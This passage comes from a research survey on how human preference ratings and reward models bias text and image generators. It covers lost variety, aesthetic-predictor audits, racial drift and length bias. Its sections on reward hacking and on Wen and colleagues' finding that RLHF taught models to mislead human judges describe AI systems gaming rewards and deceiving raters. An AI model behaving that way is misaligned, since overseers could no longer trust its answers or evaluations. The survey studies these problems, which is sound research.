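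Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. Lost variety among correct answers made up about 83% of the total loss on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

Other results show narrowing without preference tuning. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. They measured error as how much probability would have to move for the answers to match the target. For Mistral 7B, whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, the error rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the tuned one. In OLMo-2 it rose from 0.24 to 0.32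 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Preference tuning therefore seems to worsen a problem that starts earlier.

Optimisation can also reduce a model's variety when raters do not prefer typical text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes the model towards less variety, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this push. Even with the penalty, errors in the reward can have large effects. If a reward model scored joke B 0.2 units too high, with α at zero and β at 0.1, the tuned model would tell joke B 76% of the time, although joke A was the most typical.

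This example suggests a way to distinguish the explanations, because typicality bias should push the model towards responses that were already likely under the base model, whereas reward errors could favour any response. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable each family's stories were to the other family's base model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average surprise per token by 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24.9% for Zephyr, but after DPO the reductions were slightly smaller (7.0% and 24.0%). DPO did not make the stories more typical by this measure. This is only an approximate test, because the theory concerns the generator's own base model rather than another family's.

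Sometimes the repetition comes from a particular set of training documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes earlier work that traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Models can also be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two answers match, or their average similarity, and compared models with people. On three opinion surveys, the answers from three of the four tuned models were between 1.6 and 2.9 times as repetitive as people's. For solutions to programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. Training on more human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether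 they started above or below it. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not inevitably reduce variety. This doesn't rule out typicality bias, because collecting more preference pairs would not remove a bias that most raters share.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a way to recover variety without further training. The user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so it should tell the most typical joke when asked for one, but describe a whole range of jokes when asked for several with probabilities. They prove that such a description can reproduce the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities are accurate, but no prompt can guarantee that they are.

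In their tests with models from 2025, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as asking for one response at a time. For poems written by Tulu 3 after DPO, it retained about 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% when asking for one poem at a time. However, simply asking for a list gives much of the same improvement. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and up to 512 responses per prompt.

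| Test | One response at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues: stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues: jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Geng and colleagues: chat, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Geng and colleagues: chat, GPT-5.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Geng and colleagues: stories, Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
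| Geng and colleagues: stories, GPT-5.5 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 8.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report average dissimilarity as a percentage, while Geng and colleagues estimate the number of distinct responses that meet a quality threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' study, plain lists achieved 59% to 89% of the gain. People who rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4 also gave similar scores to plain lists (2.93) and lists with probabilities (3.01), but a lower score to single requests (1.83).

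In Geng and colleagues' tests, plain lists did better than lists with probabilities for chat. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and collected many more responses than earlier work. For stories, lists with probabilities did better, but largely because more of the stories passed the quality threshold. For Claude, 19% of stories from plain lists passed, compared with 47% from lists with probabilities and 80% from single requests. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling performed about the same as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

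A more specific use is to stop models from giving characters in different stories the same names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write stories with blanks for the names, then propose sets of names with probabilities. This reduced repetition by 89% on average. Banning common names worked less well because the models began to repeat other names.

The success of these prompts shows that tuned models retain knowledge of many possible answers. Jang and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o. When asked to sample from a 70/30 distribution, it chose the first option every time, but it described the distribution correctly when asked to. The prompts could work whether the narrowing came from typicality bias, supervised fine-tuning or optimisation, so their success does not identify the cause. The prompts also do not fully reverse the narrowing. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored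 some layers of tuned models to their state before post-training, which increased variety even when the prompt already asked for probabilities.

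## Audits of the scoring models trained on ratings

Generators are often trained using a scoring model that learned from ratings, so researchers can look for biases in that model as well as in the ratings. In an audit, they give a trained reward model or aesthetic predictor inputs with known properties and see which of these raise the score. This requires no raters, and the same input always gets the same score, so an audit can cover hundreds of thousands of images. In a small audit, Mannering and colleagues edited photographs and found that more attractive faces scored higher.

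An audit shows which features a model rewards, but not why. If a model gives landscapes high scores, its raters may have preferred landscapes, or they may have had no such preference but happened to see well-made landscapes and badly made abstract images. The bias could also come from the underlying network, usually a model such as CLIP that learned from captioned images before any ratings were collected.

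The base model can have a lasting effect on what a reward model favours. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared text reward models built on the Llama and Gemma families and found systematic differences in the values they reward. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the data.

Models trained on people's choices can also have opposite biases. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of software that fills in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 favours bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore favours dim, simple and muted ones, even though its developers had observed that people typically prefer vivid images. The study's evidence is a set of example images, but it suggests that a scoring model's bias may not match its raters' taste.

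### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, built an aesthetic predictor to pick out attractive images from a collection of 5.86 billion. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on the selected images, and researchers also use the predictor to judge generated images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the predictor using about 1.2 billion captioned images and 330,000 artworks. It also draws on code, a blog post and an unlisted video to reconstruct how LAION made the predictor.

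LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone. It takes CLIP's numerical description of an image and estimates how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. The ratings used to train it came from three datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Raters | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA: competition photographs | 255,530 | Members of a photography website | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions: generated images | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
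| LAION-Logos: images from the web | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

Fifty volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings of generated images. Nobody surveyed the raters, but Taylor and colleagues infer that most were English-speaking photographers or Western AI enthusiasts. Schuhmann also relied on his own taste, choosing the type of network by looking at its results and using each dataset once because, he said, that looked best to him.

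The three datasets measure slightly different things. The photographers judged how well a picture suited a competition's theme, while the AI enthusiasts judged each image on its own. In AVA, photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, and voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs. The predictor learned only from average scores, so it could not distinguish a photograph that divided voters from one that everyone found mediocre.

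Taylor and colleagues counted scores of 6.5 or more as high, because a popular version of LAION's dataset keeps only images with those scores. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored that high. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
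|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

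Taylor and colleagues describe this pattern as an imperial gaze, in which Western taste decides what counts as good art. The predictor also seems to give low scores to pictures of objects wherever the objects come from, which Taylor and colleagues accept may partly explain the pattern. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median score as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of all. A better test of cultural bias would compare paintings with paintings. Whatever the cause, a filter set at 6.5 removes every African, Islamic and Egyptian work in the museum's collection.

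The second collection, 81,444 images from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, is mainly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher. The predictor gave high scores to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

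The predictor seems to favour recognisable people and places. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it really measures photorealism, perhaps because about 60% of its training images were photographs, but two results fit this explanation less well. Impressionist paintings had a median score of 5.89, slightly above the 5.87 for Realist ones. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of an image generator, found that the predictor also gave disproportionately high scores to anime, though only in a small set of chosen examples.

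For the captioned images, Taylor and colleagues measured whether a word appears more often in the captions of high-scoring images than in the dataset as a whole:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{score} \geq 6.5)}{P(w)}.$$

A positive value means the filter keeps images with that word more often than chance, and a negative value means it keeps them less often. Of all the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest value. Words for men, LGBTQ people, Jews and Muslims had negative values, while words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians had positive ones.

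The predictor scores images without their captions, so these results don't show that replacing a man with a woman raises an image's score. Captions that mention women may accompany more portraits and fewer product photographs. The difference still affects which images a generator is trained on. Taylor and colleagues point out that inclusion can also be harmful, because generators trained on more images of women could make it easier to produce sexual images of them without their consent.

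### Requests for ugly images

Unlike an aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, a reward model is supposed to take it into account, so an ugly image should score well if the user asked for one. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML.

One audit used a language model to rewrite 300 captions of ordinary photographs so that each asked for two to four supposedly bad qualities, such as poor lighting, missing detail or negative emotion. The descriptions of these qualities came from VisionReward's guidelines, which tell annotators what to mark down. Ten generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. A language model judged which of the two images better fitted the rewritten prompt, and its judgements agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect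 agreement).

The table shows how often each scoring model gave the higher score to the image that fitted the rewritten prompt better. Guessing would give 50%.

| Scoring model | Trained on preferences | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
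| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

In one example, the rewritten prompt asked for poor lighting and no background detail. HPSv3 gave a score of 11.56 to the polished image, which did not match the prompt, and 0.17 to the image that did.

CLIP and BLIP, another model that matches images with text, did well without any preference training. PickScore, ImageReward, MPS and HPSv2.1 each started from one of these two models and did worse, which suggests that preference training caused the problem. The comparison provides less evidence about HPSv3, which started from a different network.

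The instructions to raters may explain some of the differences. HPSv2.1, whose raters put image quality ahead of the prompt, did little better than guessing. PickScore, whose users judged images for their own prompts, did best of the preference-trained models. Guo and colleagues accept that the models do what their developers intended, but they object to that intention.

The test is also somewhat one-sided. The other published accuracy measures imply that the uglier image was the correct choice in nearly every pair, so a model that always scored the uglier image higher would do very well. High accuracy therefore shows that a model doesn't mark ugly images down, but not that it understands the prompt.

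Another test compared happy faces with versions that an image editor had made sad, afraid or angry. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher than the happy one in 44% of cases for sadness, 32% for fear and 19% for anger. BLIP did so in 95%, 79% and 96% of cases, respectively. However, only the unhappy faces had been edited, so a model that penalised traces of editing would produce the same pattern.

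Guo and colleagues then collected 2,928 real photographs from AVA with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. For each one, a generator made a clean image of the same content from a caption that left out the style. HPSv3 scored both images against a caption that asked for the style, and gave the clean one 5.9 points more on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

HPSv3 gave about 10,000 paintings an average score of 5.86, which would place them tenth of 12 on its August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. On a conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) add that Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73. Attractive generated images typically score between 10 and 15.

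HPSv3 may still predict raters' choices correctly, since many raters might prefer a polished generated image to *The Scream*, but the low scores are evidence against using it to measure artistic quality.

Generators tuned on such scores can have the same problem. DanceFlux, which was tuned partly on HPSv2.1, failed about 64% of the time to make an image that fitted the rewritten prompt better than its ordinary image did. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore followed the rewritten prompts about as often as it had before tuning (p = 0.57).

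### The case for and against a universal aesthetic

Guo and colleagues agree that people have an average taste in a statistical sense, but they argue that it describes no actual user and that a generator should not apply it to someone who has asked for something else. Artists often use ugliness deliberately, as the Dada movement did in response to the First World War. A generator that makes a grieving face cheerful changes what the picture means.

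Guo and colleagues also fear that people will adapt to the generators. Users who always receive polished images may come to think that good images look like that, and their ratings will then train the next model. Guo and colleagues call this reversed alignment, but they report no experiment that shows it happening. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related concern, value capture, in which a simple number, such as a step count or a grade average, replaces the richer value it was meant to represent.

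A shared standard is easier to defend when the user hasn't stated a wish. Someone who types "a dog in a park" hasn't specified the lighting or colour, but the generator must still choose them. Suppose 70% of users would prefer style A and 30% would prefer style B. A generator that always uses A satisfies 70% of them. One that picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, at random, satisfies only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

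A general score can detect flaws that nearly everyone dislikes. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) measured how images changed over repeated rounds of editing. An aesthetic score fell as the images got worse, and it correlated at 0.78 with people's quality ratings. It was less useful for judging cultural authenticity, and often stayed in its middle range when people gave the lowest possible rating.

The calculation with styles A and B assumes one image per request. A service that shows four images could include both styles. A fixed default also disappoints the same 30% of users every time, unless they can change it.

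Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general preferences by default if it obeys explicit requests. They cite Google's Nano Banana as evidence that this is possible, because it makes attractive images and also followed the rewritten prompts well. In their poster, they call for a setting that lets users decide how strongly general preferences apply.

Taylor and colleagues reject the idea of a single aesthetic score. They want developers to measure specific properties, such as photorealism, and say which ones they favour. Someone would still have to decide how much photorealism is desirable, but users could see that decision and choose a different generator. Their argument is strongest when scores are used to filter training data. A clear prompt can override a generator's default, but it may not produce good abstract art if the generator was trained on very little of it.

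### Drift in race and gender

Raising an image's score can also change who appears in it. *Bias at the End of the Score* tested this with ReNO, a method that adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise the image's score. The researchers first searched for noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. They then applied ReNO to that noise under the same prompt. They classified the person's apparent race before and after by comparing each image with portraits of people who had reported their own race.

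When the noise was adjusted to raise the HPS score, 89.2% of images of people not initially classified as white changed to white. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images initially classified as white almost always stayed that way. Adjusting the noise to lower the score mostly left the apparent race of people who were not white unchanged, so changing the noise does not alone explain the drift.

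CLIP has no preference training, so some drift can occur without any influence from raters. HPS started from CLIP and drifted much further, which suggests that preference training increased the drift. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the raters' choices from the effect of the images they saw. It also used CLIP to measure similarity to the portraits, so CLIP's errors could affect the classification.

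By contrast, PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The prompts were ordinary, such as one for a full-body photo of a woman eating pizza.

The researchers also scored existing, unaltered images from sets designed to show the same scene with people of different races and genders. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest on average, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest".

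The largest gender differences involved occupations. Images tended to score higher when they showed the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation in the United States. But men also scored higher for many mostly female occupations, with no similar exceptions in favour of women. These differences were smaller when the image included a uniform or a workplace. Higher scores for the more common gender in an occupation resemble typicality bias, but they could come from CLIP's captioned training images as easily as from raters.

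The images in each set also differ in small ways, such as earrings, facial hair or background. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) objects that no earlier audit had separated the effect of an attribute from the effect of other differences in composition, or a preference for a group from a preference for fidelity. For instance, if an image generator makes more mistakes when it draws Asian faces, a scoring model that penalises only mistakes will give those faces lower scores. This would be just as unfair, but better images might fix it without new ratings.

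### Wordy, vague and flattering answers

With text, researchers can rewrite an answer to change one feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They also asked people to judge the same pairs of original and rewritten answers, to see where a model's scores departed from human preferences.

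A language model asked to change one feature of an answer may also tidy up the rest. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites and left out the original. Both had been through the model, whereas in Guo and colleagues' emotion test only the unhappy faces had been edited.

The study reports how often a model chose the version with the added feature and how often its choice conflicted with the majority of three people. A model and the people could choose the flattering answer equally often, in half of the pairs, and still disagree about every pair.

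Four open reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Three commercial language models from 2024 and 2025, used as judges, chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models chose the flattering answer less often than people did.

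Some of the conflict probably comes from uncertain human judgements. The study's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure, and the raters scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery. The comparison is rough because raters could also call a tie. Still, a majority based on such divided votes is a poor standard. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three judges for that trait were the researchers.

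Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

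The researchers conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. This is plausible for structure, which was preferred 65.5% of the time in the data and 89.5% of the time by the models. But the models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, less than the 54.4% in the data. The conflict over jargon may be between two groups of people, since those who labelled the training data chose it far more often than those who judged the rewritten pairs.

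To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in conflict with people (points) | 95% confidence interval |
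|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. The added examples always put the feature in the rejected answer, so a model trained on them learns to penalise it whether or not people dislike it. This is a poor correction for structure, which people liked about as much as the models did. After training on length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1% but still more often than people did (33.7%).

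## How biases grow in training, and attempts to correct them

A slight bias in a reward model can greatly change a generator, because training repeatedly selects for high scores. The simplest kind of selection, best-of-n, needs no training. The generator produces n outputs for one prompt, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest.

Suppose the reward is R = Q + 0.3F, where Q is quality and F is an irrelevant feature such as length. Across the generator's outputs, Q and F are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. R then has a variance of 1 + 0.3² = 1.09 and a standard deviation of about 1.044. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-reward output of 16 has an average reward of 1.766 × 1.044, or about 1.84.

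Some of that reward comes from quality and some from the feature. For normal variables, the expected value of F at a given reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid R] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\,R = \frac{0.3}{1.09}\,R \approx 0.275\,R.$$

Choosing the best of 16 therefore raises F, the irrelevant feature, by an average of 0.275 × 1.84, or about 0.51 standard deviations. Quality rises by 1.69, compared with 1.77 if the reward measured only quality. This reduces the gain in quality by only about 4%, so a test of quality would probably miss the bias.

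Best-of-n has diminishing returns, and even choosing the best of 1,000 outputs raises the feature F by only 0.93 standard deviations. RLHF can raise it much further. The ideal generator under the RLHF objective weights each output's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, which for normal distributions raises the average of F by 0.3/β and average quality by 1/β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 therefore increases the rise in F from 0.3 to 3 standard deviations, but quality would have to rise by 10, which no real generator could manage. Quality is limited because an answer can't be more than completely correct, while a feature such as length can keep increasing. Once quality stops rising, any further gain in reward has to come from the feature.

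### Longer answers

Length was the first bias that researchers followed through training in detail. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the gain in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the model before RLHF.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried combining several reward models. This reduced reward hacking, in which a generator raises its score without getting better, but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. Combining models therefore helps little against a preference for length that all of them learned from their raters.

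More recent results show the same growth with DPO. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people made 30,847 judgements of paired answers. Answers with at least 1.5 times as many words as the alternative won about 73% of the time. After DPO on these judgements, the average answer length rose from 289 to 385 tokens for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 310 to 378 for one with 8 billion.

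Answers with Markdown formatting won almost exactly as often as long ones, but DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown. In the smaller model the rate rose from 58% to 62%, which could be due to chance. The strength of a bias in the labels therefore does not predict how much it will grow. One possible reason for the difference is that DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so its loss depends directly on length.

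### Approval without correctness

Training can also raise people's approval of answers without making the answers more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared their judgements with the known solutions. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages of text.

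After RLHF, people were more likely to judge the model's answers correct, but the model was hardly any better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

This is stronger evidence of harm than the experiments on length, because extra length can be useful, but a wrong answer is wrong even if a rater approves of it. The time limit probably matters, and people with an hour for each program might have caught more errors. But raters who produce training data also work quickly, and their mistakes become part of the reward.

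### Narrowing in image generators

Image generators can lose variety as their reward scores rise. Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) tracked this in *ImageReFL* as they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 scores with ReFL, the method from *ImageReward* that corrects a generator at a late denoising step. The images became more attractive, but the faces grew more alike and similar patches of light appeared in the backgrounds. To measure variety, the researchers used a vision network called DINO to turn each image into a list of numbers, then averaged the distances between images made from the same prompt. This average fell as the HPSv2.1 score rose.

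Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this narrowing preference mode collapse. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different things, with 800 prompts for each of four kinds of variety:

- For faces, a recognition network measures the average similarity between people in portraits. The prompts vary age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows.
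- For styles, the benchmark finds the closest real artwork to each generated image and estimates how much of a large art collection the generator covers, relative to a sample of real art.
- For layout, an object detector draws boxes around the requested objects, and the score is 1 minus the average overlap between boxes in images from the same prompt.
- For tone, the score adds together the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the images.

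The researchers tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with four methods. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO adapt group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several outputs for a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. SRPO and the researchers' own method, D²-Align, pass the reward's gradient back into the generator. GenEval tests whether the requested objects appear correctly.

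| Generator | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Variation in layout | Spread of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
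| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two generators with the highest HPSv2.1 scores did worst on GenEval and on every measure of variety. Flow-GRPO covered about a quarter as many styles as the untuned generator. Twenty human evaluators also saw 80 sets of images and picked the generator that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. If the five generators had performed equally, each would have been chosen 20% of the time.

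The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of training. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps, while SRPO and D²-Align tuned the generator for 20. A step involves different computation in each method, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but some of the collapse may come from training for too long.

Selection alone can also remove variety. In *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) analyse methods that generate several images at once and, partway through, replace lower-scoring ones with copies of higher-scoring ones. They prove that as the weight on the reward increases, the chance that every image becomes a copy of the highest-scoring one approaches 100%.

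For example, a sampler might replace four unfinished images, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, by drawing four copies from them, each with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. When λ is 1, the highest-reward image has a 33% chance of filling each place and about a 1% chance of filling all four. When λ is 10, those chances rise to 86% and 56%. Later random steps can make the copies differ again, but they begin with the same composition.

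### Oversaturation

The evidence that preference tuning oversaturates images is weaker than the evidence that it makes them less varied. Chen, Hu and colleagues describe widespread overexposure in the tuned generators' images, but their tone score measures only how much the images differ from one another in tone. The score would therefore fall whether the images all became vivid or all became dull.

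*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs from Pick-a-Pic in which the user chose an image with unnatural colours. It also shows images from Flow-GRPO whose colours are less natural than those from a generator tuned on photographs. These are selected examples, so they don't establish how often the problem occurs.

A direct test would compare average saturation before and after tuning, using the same prompts and settings. The settings matter because high guidance, which makes a generator follow its prompt more closely, can oversaturate images even without preference tuning. Sorokin and colleagues used guidance for their original generators but not for the tuned ones, because each worked best that way. Comparing colour between the two would therefore mix the effects of tuning and guidance.

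### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a penalty for length. The penalty can strengthen other biases, because features of an answer tend to occur together.

Suppose a reward model gives length and a confident tone a weight of 0.3 each, and the two have a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers contain more qualifications. Under the same normal model as before, tuning raises confidence by only (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3)/β, or 0.15/β, because the preference for length partly offsets the preference for confidence. If the developer removes length from the reward, confidence rises by 0.3/β, twice as much. Answers also become shorter than they were before tuning, because confident answers tend to be short.

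Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They tested it in May 2026 by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The penalty subtracted up to eight reward units per 100 tokens, and they ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
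| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which needs written answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test and the model's tendency to give in to the user did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear that the reward for length shifted to confidence in particular, because stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15. A model under pressure to be brief may lose accuracy simply because it works through less of the problem.

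*BA-DPO* describes a similar case. R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, reduced answers to an average of 138 tokens at its published strength. Markdown appeared in 70% of its answers, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

Flattery could grow in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which the writer asks who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty might therefore favour flattering responses, although this did not happen in the training run.

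Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of existing responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. In their proof, only the starting generator changes, while the reward model, the correction and the test responses stay the same. The test results are therefore identical, but tuning leads to different outcomes. To find out what a correction does, a developer has to tune a generator, or at least select among its outputs, and then measure quality and other biases in the resulting responses. This still misses any biases that the developer didn't think to measure.

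A fixed test can make a length correction look more successful than it is. Lamparth and colleagues tested one published correction on five reward models. When they pooled all the prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. When they compared answers to the same prompt, however, four of the corrected models gave higher scores to shorter answers on a test of general instructions, and all five gave higher scores to longer answers on maths problems. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring answers after the correction reduced maths accuracy by 3.6 points. None of the 30 published corrections in their survey came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

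### Editing the reward model

BiasReducer, which Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, describe, changes only the last layer of a reward model. That layer multiplies a list of numbers h, which represents the answer, by a list of weights w and adds up the results. The researchers first train a small network to recognise features such as length and confidence within h, using natural differences between answers and deliberate rewrites. They then find the direction C in which h changes along with the feature and subtract part of the weight in that direction:

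$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

When λ is 1, moving an answer's representation along C no longer changes its score. The researchers choose λ separately for each feature and limit how much accuracy the reward model may lose on ordinary pairs. For a new dataset, the method identifies the features that affect the scores most and applies the edits for those features. It doesn't require data on which answers people preferred, but someone still has to supply the list of possible biases.

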